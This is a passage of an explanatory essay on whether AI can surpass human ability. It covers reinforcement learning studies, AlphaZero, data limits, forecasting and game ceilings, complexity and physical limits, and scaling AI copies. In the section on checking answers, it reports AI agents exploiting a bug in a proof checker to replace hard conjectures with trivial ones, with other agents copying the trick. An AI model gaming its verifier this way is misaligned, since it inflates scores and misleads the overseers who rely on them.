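Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert in their fictional world correct knowledge of only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. The model still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. It did worse when they wrote more about other subjects, where they often repeated misconceptions.

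Somebody already knew every answer in that test. Abreu and colleagues also tried questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who taught a certain musician, and another where that teacher was born, but saying where the musician's teacher was born requires both facts. Their model had learned nearly all the individual facts, but it answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer of the right type. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it scored over 60 percent.

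So a model can combine facts from different people, but it doesn't automatically draw every conclusion that follows from what it has read. The larger of the two models in these experiments had only about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. But Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were not much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. They note that their framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

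### Learning from results

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, had no human examples to imitate. People gave it the rules, and it learned from games against itself by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
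3. AlphaZero plays complete games against itself in this way.
4. Training changes the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

The improved network then guides a better search. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in all three games with this method, and it beat Stockfish, then the leading chess engine. In Go, the earlier program AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and beat Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger. The imitation argument doesn't apply to these programs because their feedback comes from the rules of the game, which determine the winner correctly however strong the players are.

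Developers now use a related method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train language models after pretraining. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each answer. This program is the verifier, a term that also covers a person or experiment that can tell whether an answer is right. For a mathematics problem, the program might compare the model's final answer with a known one, and for a programming task it might run tests on the code. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

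AlphaZero begins reinforcement learning with random moves, while a language model begins it with everything it learned from human text. That knowledge is a huge advantage, but it may also keep the model close to solutions that people would have written. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has.

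### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

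pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original, or base, model solves the easier problem 30 percent of the time and the harder one 1 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90 percent of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. But if each model gets 256 attempts at each problem and needs only one success to solve it, the base model would score about 96 percent on average and the trained model only 50.

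Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

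A model that makes hundreds of attempts might find some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong. For 24 of them, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that training on the outputs of a stronger model, by contrast, can add new ways of reasoning. But this requires a stronger model to exist already, so it can't take AI past the strongest existing model.

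Several other papers dispute this conclusion. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Learning from Less* (2026), report that reinforcement learning does expand reasoning ability when an attempt counts as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that much longer training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can also take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that both sides may be right about different problems, because training makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce something new at the edge of its ability.

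Much of the later evidence resembles what Yue and colleagues found. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one training run on a model with 14 billion parameters raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training can make the model settle on one approach and stop trying a rarer one that would have worked.

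*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) makes the broadest of these comparisons, between 20 publicly released models and the models they were trained from. Yang divides the improvement into three parts: finishing answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. This last part, minus the problems that only the base model could solve, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five (3.5 percent) held up when the models tried again or when someone read the solutions.

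On this evidence, short runs of reinforcement learning on small and medium-sized models add few new abilities. The models in Yang's study had at most 32 billion parameters, and all had already learned to reason at length before the study's training began. Much larger runs could have different results. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after pretraining have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Frontier models have also produced new mathematical results, though it isn't clear from these which stage of training was responsible.

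The distinction between new abilities and those that were "already there" also only makes sense for a number of attempts that someone could realistically make. Yue and colleagues admit that even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. An untrained AlphaZero would likewise eventually play a perfect game of chess, but nobody would say that it could already play perfect chess.

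Even if reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, it could still take a model past humans, because some of the base model's rare successes may be things that people can't do. Once training has made some rare successes common, other solutions that used to be too rare to reinforce may appear often enough for the next round to reward them. This requires the model to keep trying different approaches, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured would be a serious obstacle if larger runs had the same effect.

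### Could a model invent concepts that humans lack?

Lerchner claims that computation can't form basic new concepts without an experiencing agent. This "abstraction barrier" is a reason to think that none of this would produce fundamentally new ideas. On this view, a language model can recombine the concepts in its training data but can't add to them.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If so, test scores may be rising rapidly only because models are mastering what people already know, and progress could slow once they have.

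Many people will share this expectation, but it doesn't come from an experiment. The comparison is also demanding, because no individual scientist before Newton could have worked out general relativity from the books of the time. It took many people more than two centuries, and they had new instruments and observations that the imaginary model does not get. The model's failure would show that reading alone can't replace centuries of science, but not that the model was less inventive than the best human with the same books.

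A fairer test would be whether a model could take the next step from the data available, as Johannes Kepler did when he used Brahe's records to find that planets move in ellipses. Models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics, which gives Lerchner's view some support. But that result concerns particular models and training methods, and Lerchner's claim is about computation in general.

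AlphaZero is evidence on the other side, because it can't have learned its ways of judging a position from human games. Lerchner could reply that the rules of chess had already turned the game into symbols, so AlphaZero never had to work out what the pieces or squares were. A scientist, by contrast, often has to decide what the relevant objects are.

Genewein and colleagues think overcoming the barrier may require AI systems to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by acting in the world. If that were enough, the barrier would limit systems trained mainly on human text but not AI as a whole. Lerchner makes the stronger claim that computation without experience can never do this, and only that claim would rule out a technical solution.

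### What happens when the human data runs out?

AI developers have relied on more and more text, but the supply of useful new text has not grown as quickly as their models. Genewein and colleagues call this problem the data wall and cite an estimate that developers could reach it this decade. Models can write more text, but simply training new models on old models' output can make the new models stagnate or get worse.

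If developers ran out of text, progress from pretraining would slow at whatever level models had reached, which might be below the best humans in one field and above them in another. Genewein and colleagues see several ways around this data wall. A model can use extra computation on a problem, and its best answers can then help train the next model, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its own search. Models can also gather data from simulations or from their work with users. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the data wall may slow progress without stopping it.

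A shortage of high-quality data would be more closely tied to human ability. AI companies increasingly pay experts to show models how to do difficult work. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, and other companies turn real software into training tasks. Like the human help that Ng describes, expert examples stop helping once the model is as good as the best experts, because nobody can provide a better one.

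The research organisation Forethought calls this limit the "human-quality ceiling" in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It expects the ceiling to slow progress but gives two reasons why AI could pass it. First, setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so people can build training tasks whose best solutions are better than their own. Second, an AI system can produce better work than usual by thinking about a problem for much longer, and developers can then train it to reach that standard quickly.

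Forethought focuses mainly on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. It argues that losing human examples would make every step harder by about the same amount, which would not prevent progress from speeding up. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

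This depends on the penalty staying the same. If the first improvement took as long as before, the second twice as long as before and the third four times as long, each would take 12 months and progress would not speed up. The penalty could grow like this if good training problems became harder to write, or answers harder to check, as AI improved. Forethought points out that developers in many fields already use data close to the best human standard. It thinks progress there may not have slowed, which would suggest that the penalty is small. But this evidence only covers performance at or below the ceiling, and the argument is about what happens above it.

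AI systems that invent new methods face another difficulty, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer, the design they are built on, partly because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist. Because AI still needs far more examples than a person to learn something new, the system might be worse than human researchers at using its own invention. It could write the missing material itself, but Forethought notes that AI-written training data is often less effective.

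Forethought doubts that these problems would make a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It notes that progress in software means getting the same ability from less data and computation, which doesn't require ever more text. It is less confident about the period before AI matches human researchers, when a lack of examples of skills such as choosing promising experiments could cause significant delays.

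### Which answers are cheap to check?

AlphaZero and Forethought's route past human experts both depend on being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Doing this takes far more resources in some kinds of work than in others.

| Task | How to check an answer | Cost and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | Apply the rules to the finished game | Almost free and fully reliable |
| Mathematics with a known answer | Compare the final answers | Very cheap, but wrong reasoning can pass |
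| Formal mathematical proof | Run a proof-checking program | Cheap once someone has written the problem in the program's language |
| Software | Run tests | Usually cheap, but tests can miss faults |
| New drugs, materials or physical theories | Do experiments | Often slow and expensive |
| Business strategy, long-range forecasts | Wait for the outcome | Slow, and luck affects the result |
| Essays, legal arguments, research plans | Ask experts | Expensive, and experts disagree |

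In the first few of these fields, training can generate millions of attempts and reward the best ones, even if no human could have produced them. But a drug company can't test a million candidate drugs on patients, and Genewein and colleagues note that new organisms and complex weather systems are too complicated to simulate precisely over long periods. Expert judgement is limited in a different way, because experts may not recognise an answer that is better than any they could have written.

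Automatic verifiers can also have faults that a capable system will exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. An automatic score can therefore rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure.

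Developers could still produce superhuman ability in a field without an easy way to check answers if skills learned elsewhere carried over to it. Yang's study gives a little evidence that this can happen. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and most had seen hardly any physics during reinforcement learning. The 16 whose base models could nearly always finish their answers within the length limit all became more reliable at physics, by about 3 percentage points on average. But physics problems with definite answers resemble mathematics problems much more than most work in law or business does. Forethought judges that the benefits of reinforcement learning still carry over only to a limited extent. If that remains true, even automating AI research may require separate training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

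## How much room the task leaves above human performance

An AI system can't score above the task ceiling, however well it learns. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so AI has no room to outperform an attentive child.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, compares two tasks with far more headroom. Computers are astronomically better than people at multiplying large numbers, while their lead in chess is large but much less extreme. Headroom also depends on what a test counts. The astronomical lead in multiplication is in speed, and someone with a pencil and enough time can usually get the right product too, so a test that counted only correct answers would show little headroom.

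### Chance and missing information in forecasts

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

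p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) is irreducible error, which remains even if the forecaster uses all the available information perfectly. If an event's true chance is 0.8, this floor is 0.16. Someone who says 0.7 has an expected score of 0.17, only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to only slightly outperform trained people at political forecasting, and they rely on a limit of this kind.

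But the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the events with a chance of 0.8 are an even mixture of two kinds, one that always happens and one that happens 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who can't tell them apart does best by saying 0.8 every time, which scores 0.16. With enough information to distinguish them, the forecaster can score 0 on the first kind and 0.24 on the second, for an average of 0.12. The better information lowers the score by 0.04, four times as much as perfect use of the old information did. In general, new information lowers the floor by the variance of the chances it reveals.

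In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (first written in 2016), Kaj Sotala argues that people are not close to the limits of prediction. Much of his evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project. At the end of its first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.125, against 0.185 for the others (lower is better). The project's published scores are twice as high because it counted the errors on "yes" and "no" separately. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects of the questions, so the other participants evidently missed a lot that they could have found out or worked out.

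By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.035, although easier questions may explain part of the fall. The best possible score is 0, so a perfect forecaster would have beaten them by only 0.035 on those questions. The tournament therefore shows plenty of room above ordinary forecasters but little above the best ones, at least on questions like these.

A small improvement in the Brier score can still be worth a lot of money. For example, a betting market might sell a contract for 70 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens. If the true chance is 80 percent, a buyer who knows this can expect a profit of 10 cents, or 14 percent of the price. The market's error would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.01.

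### Games under perfect play

Checkers and chess involve no chance and no hidden information, so each has a fixed result if neither player makes a mistake. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the result for checkers is a draw. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position with a known result. The program can't lose, whichever colour it plays. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used a supercomputer to show that Othello is also a draw.

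A checkers program can be clearly superhuman without winning many more games than the best human would. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. A perfect program would never lose to him, but it would probably draw most of their games. Schaeffer's program Chinook was already much stronger than every human by 1996, so the later proof could do little to improve its results against people.

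Chess has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 possible positions, against 5 × 10^20 for checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. Many experts believe that it is also a draw under perfect play. If they are right, chess ratings have a ceiling too. The Elo formula can be turned round to give the rating lead, d, of a player who scores a share s of the points:

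d = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

If an opponent draws half its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 0.75 per game on average, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 Elo points. The table repeats the calculation for other opponents.

| Share of games the opponent draws | Perfect player's score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 512 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
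| 90% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 99% | 0.505 | 3 |

An engine that drew 90 percent of its games against perfect play and lost the rest would be only 35 Elo points below the top in direct play, and no opponent, however intelligent, could open a bigger gap. Nobody knows what share of its games Stockfish would draw against perfect play.

The calculation covers only games between the two players. Perfect play in this sense guarantees only the best result possible against a perfect opponent. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their proof does not always show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. A player who only avoided losing might draw with amateurs whom a good engine would beat easily. To get the highest possible rating, a player would also have to be good at leading weaker opponents into mistakes.

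### How far chess and Go programs are ahead

CCRL (2026), a team that tests chess engines against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in blitz, a fast form of chess, in May 2026. Magnus Carlsen led the human list that month with 2840, according to the Chess.com article *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). At face value, the 952-point gap means Stockfish would score 99.6 points in 100 games against Carlsen, but engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable, and these two also come from different time limits. In February, CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 on a separate list for Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Much of the difference between the two Stockfish ratings may come from the list rather than the engine.

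Chess engines are still improving. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 Elo points between versions 17 and 18, and up to 44 between versions 18 and 19. Stockfish 19 also won more than three times as many game pairs against Stockfish 18 as it lost. In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours, so neither benefits from an opening that favours one side. A perfect player would never lose a pair, so Stockfish 18's many losses show that it still had room to improve, even though it was already far stronger than Carlsen.

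Go has no direct equivalent of this comparison, but match results suggest a large lead. Around the start of 2017, a version of AlphaGo called Master won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. An unbroken run of wins doesn't give a finite Elo lead, but a player with a 512-point lead, who would be expected to win 95 percent of games, would win 60 in a row only about 5 percent of the time. Master's lead in these games was therefore probably larger than 512 points, though the fast pace probably helped the machine. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, which adds roughly 360 points, measured in play between the two programs.

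### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles every T days, it grows from e to a useless size E in

t = T · log₂(E/e) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. The gains may be smaller in the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, so each further improvement in measurement adds less time to the forecast. Meteorologists often put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

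Lawrence generalizes from such cases in a passage that Sotala quotes. He argues that there is usually a point in the future beyond which uncertainty dominates and more computing power does not help, and he concludes that this limits how intelligent anything can be.

Sotala accepts the limit but sees no reason to think that humans are near it. Weather forecasting once depended largely on guesswork, and it became far more reliable when meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere. The atmosphere was just as chaotic afterwards, so earlier forecasters had been far below the limit without knowing it.

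People's failures at other kinds of forecasting are harder to interpret. Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this as a sign that the task is impossible, because large historical events are too complex to predict. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have predicted how.

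Experts would also fail if the clues existed but were too subtle for people to notice, so we can't locate the task ceiling just by observing that every human expert has failed. Sotala points out that programs have used people's Facebook "likes" to describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Predicting a revolution is much harder, though, and no pattern in the data of 1880 could have revealed the sex of an embryo conceived years later.

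An agent that can't see far ahead may still do well by reacting quickly. The best superforecasters might not have foreseen the attacks of September 11, but Tetlock believes they could have forecast much of what followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. Similarly, a good chess player doesn't plan the whole game on the first move. Sotala therefore thinks a superintelligence could not make one plan covering every possibility, but might handle new situations much better than people do.

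### Problems that are hard for every computer

In the travelling-salesman problem that Deutsch mentions, 20 cities allow about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. Programs can avoid checking every route, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest route in every case.

Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large travelling-salesman problem quickly and exactly. They expect that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers can be checked quickly, though this question, known as P versus NP, is unsolved. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not find such a method.

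A delivery company only needs a good route on a real map, though. A method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, provided the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour. Practical programs usually come within a few percent of the shortest. Genewein and colleagues note that complexity theory often gives limits only for the worst case, and that approximate solutions can work well with far less computation.

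Even exact solutions can take much less work than the size of a problem suggests. Checkers has 5 × 10^20 positions, but the forward search in Schaeffer and colleagues' proof examined only about 10^14. Their programs saved work partly through alpha-beta search, which stops examining replies to a move once it finds one that makes the move bad. At best, this reduces a search of b^d positions to about b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves available at each turn and d is the number of turns the search looks ahead. Takizawa also solved Othello with far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted.

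For some problems, good approximations are hard to find too. One such problem is setting on/off switches to satisfy as many conditions on a long list as possible. Each condition specifies positions for three different switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is set that way. Setting each switch by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share in every case, even when all the conditions can be satisfied together. A superintelligence could therefore guarantee hardly more than coin tossing achieves on average. It could still do much better on the lists people actually need to solve, because Håstad's result also concerns the worst case.

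These limits also depend on unproven assumptions. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve some problems of this kind grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of this hypothesis that were produced with AI. If one of them is correct, some problems are easier than experts thought, although P could still differ from NP.

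Hard problems could slow progress without stopping it near human level. A program that tries every combination of on-off switches needs about a thousand times as much computing power to handle ten more switches. If most useful work were like this, huge computers would be only slightly better at it than small ones. But Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic field, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. Better methods bring larger gains than brute force, but neither kind of gain depends on how well people perform.

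### Physical limits

The brain operates very far from the physical limits on computation that Genewein and colleagues list. Landauer's principle implies that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Suppose, generously, that a brain has 100 billion neurons and that each sends 200 signals a second through each of 10,000 connections, for a total of 2 × 10^17 signals a second. A computer using the same power could perform 35,000 erasures per signal before it reached Landauer's limit, and a one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million such computers.

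The other limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit allows about 10^50 bits of processing per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound allows about 10^42 bits of information in an object with the size and mass of a brain, which has perhaps 10^15 connections. The speed of light restricts large computers because their parts must wait for signals from each other. But the fastest nerve signals take about a thousandth of a second to cross a brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time.

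Physics can set a much closer ceiling on a particular task. Large electrical transformers already pass on about 99 percent of the energy they receive, so better engineering could save at most the last 1 percent. Genewein and colleagues add that some logically possible arrangements of matter can't exist in a finite space or with finite energy, and that building things takes time and resources. They warn that such general limits don't easily show whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as "curing" ageing. Estimating how much medicine could improve therefore requires studying medicine itself.

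### What more intelligence is worth

Outside tests and games, people care less about scores than about what better thinking can achieve. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with another worker but no more land, Amodei asks how much more we would achieve with more intelligence if everything else stayed the same.

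Amodei lists several things that could hold a superintelligence back: the speed of experiments and machines, missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the examples of a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane, and a brilliant customer-support agent, who still has to wait for the customer to finish speaking. Amodei expects such obstacles to matter most at first. He thinks intelligent systems will eventually find ways around many of them, for example by designing more informative experiments, but not around physical laws. He still expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, so in his view diminishing returns are compatible with enormous change.

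The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, is much more sceptical. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that our environment puts a hard limit on what any individual's intelligence can do. A person who grew up without language or education could not solve most of the problems that an ordinary adult can. Chollet thinks that most of our ability lies outside our brains, in our civilisation, and that a better brain in the same civilisation would make little difference. As evidence, he observes that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things.

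A long-running American study of gifted people, which Sotala describes, only partly supports this claim. About 1 percent of the general population hold a patent. Among people in the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter and 7.5 percent of the highest quarter held one, as did 19 percent of a group selected as one in 10,000. More ability therefore still seems to help near the top of the human range, although gifted children may also get better schools and contacts. But 81 percent of the most select group had no patent, so Chollet is right that great ability is often not enough.

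Chollet's argument also doesn't put the limit at human level. An AI system would have access to the same books and tools that make modern people so capable, and it could improve them, as people have done for thousands of years. He expects this improvement to be gradual because it depends on a whole civilisation. That is a reason to doubt a sudden leap, but it leaves open how far the improvement could go.

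*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay on LessWrong, claims nearly the opposite, that a small increase in intelligence near Einstein's level can make a very large difference to what someone can do. The essay treats Einstein as only a little more intelligent than the other leading physicists of his time, although he achieved far more. In 1905, he published special relativity, explained Brownian motion and proposed that light comes in quanta.

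One commenter objects that Einstein may only have made his discoveries slightly before others would have. Suppose two physicists work on the same ten problems and one is always 5 percent faster. The faster one will make all ten discoveries, but the other would have made them soon after. General relativity is harder to explain this way. *Intermediate Superintelligence* reports a common opinion among physicists that the observations of the time did not require the theory, and that without Einstein it might have come much later. Another commenter thinks Einstein's advantage was an unusual ability to imagine new theories rather than general brainpower.

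Small advantages can also multiply within a single piece of work. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who spends twice as long as necessary on each, takes four times as long to finish. Differences in reliability compound too. If a project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 37 percent of projects successfully, while one who is right 99.9 percent of the time will complete 90 percent. On a test of single steps, the two would differ by less than one percentage point, which could suggest that the task left little room for improvement.

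Headroom is difficult to judge in long, open-ended work such as AI research. *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that a superintelligent researcher might be anywhere from three to a thousand times as productive as a person. The low figure would apply if progress mostly requires routine work and many experiments, and the high one if people often miss breakthroughs they could make with the data they already have. We can't tell how often they do, because there is no record of the discoveries people have missed.

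## What speed, copies and resources change

Suppose every AI system stopped improving at the level of a competent professional. Developers could still run the systems faster and run more copies of them. Whether this would amount to superintelligence depends on the task, because speed and extra copies help a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

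In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do. If the quality of AI thinking stalled at human level, no single system could be a quality superintelligence, but AI systems could still become faster and more numerous.

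Speed and numbers help with different kinds of work. A thousand copies could translate a thousand books in the time one copy takes to translate one. They would be little help with a long calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before, but a single copy running a thousand times faster would finish it a thousand times sooner. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, a collective is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. The outside world would seem slow to a faster mind. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-minute wait for a laboratory machine would feel like a week.

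Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital minds have over humans, which grow as computers improve. A human expert takes decades to train, while a copy of a program comes with everything the original has learned. Its owners can start it, pause it or move it to a better computer. Today's models can take in several books in seconds, and they have memorised large parts of the internet. Identical copies can also share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each copy. If 1,000 copies each practised a different skill, they could in principle all end up with every skill.

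Developers still usually freeze a model's parameters when training ends, so a copy that learns something on the job can't pass it on in this way until somebody trains a new version. Learning from a record of another agent's decisions can also work poorly, because that agent may have known things that the record leaves out.

### From 1,000 copies to 100 million

Genewein and colleagues imagine that the first AGI is so expensive that developers can run only 1,000 instances, or running copies, of it. Models then stop improving, but "effective compute" keeps growing tenfold a year. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently programs use it, so a program that needs half as much computation counts the same as twice as many chips. After t years, developers could run

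N(t) = 1,000 × 10^t

instances, which is 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five. They could also use the same growth to run a million instances, each a hundred times faster.

The tenfold figure combines three estimates. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They warn that every factor is uncertain, and estimates for algorithms vary especially widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7 times a year, while Genewein and colleagues cite another of about 6 times a year. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply efficiency by about 13 and the higher rate by about 7,800.

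| Assumption | Growth per year | Instances after five years |
|---|---|---|
| The rounded estimate | 10 times | 100 million |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 times | About 6 billion |
| Algorithms improve 1.7 times a year | 6.4 times | About 10 million |
| Spending on hardware stops growing | 4.5 times | About 2 million |
| Only the hardware improves | 1.5 times | About 8,000 |

Some of these estimates may not apply to running copies. Researchers often measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, and the computing power needed to run the model may not fall as quickly. Developers might also use their extra computing power for training, or to let each copy think for longer. Making one copy a hundred times faster is harder than running a hundred copies, because a language model writes one token after another and more chips can't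 do all those steps at once.

Still, most rows in the table give populations far larger than the tens of thousands of experts whom an ASI must outperform under Genewein and colleagues' definition. But the definition concerns what the system achieves, and a large population could achieve little if its members were waiting for something or repeating each other's mistakes.

### How waiting limits the gains from speed

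Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the original time goes on work that can run s times faster, the whole job runs

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which thinking takes nine and waiting for experiments takes one. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, nine years of it shrink to about three days, but the year of waiting remains. The whole project therefore runs only about 9.9 times faster. If thinking took up 99 percent of the time instead of 90, the project would run about 91 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking could not take these figures above 10 and 100.

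The law treats the slow part as fixed, but a team with almost unlimited time to think might find ways to shorten it, such as planning each experiment more carefully or running several at once. If this halved the waiting in the first example, the project would run nearly 20 times faster. Once thinking is that fast, almost all further gains have to come from reducing the waiting.

The same formula works for copies if p is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves. But it leaves out the time they spend keeping each other informed, and it assumes that their work is as good as a single mind's.

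### Do groups of AI agents outperform single ones?

In experiments, teams of today's AI agents, which are language models that plan and act over many steps, did much better than single agents on some tasks and much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, a relative gain equivalent to a rise from 40 points to about 72. On a planning game in which each step restricts the next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent.

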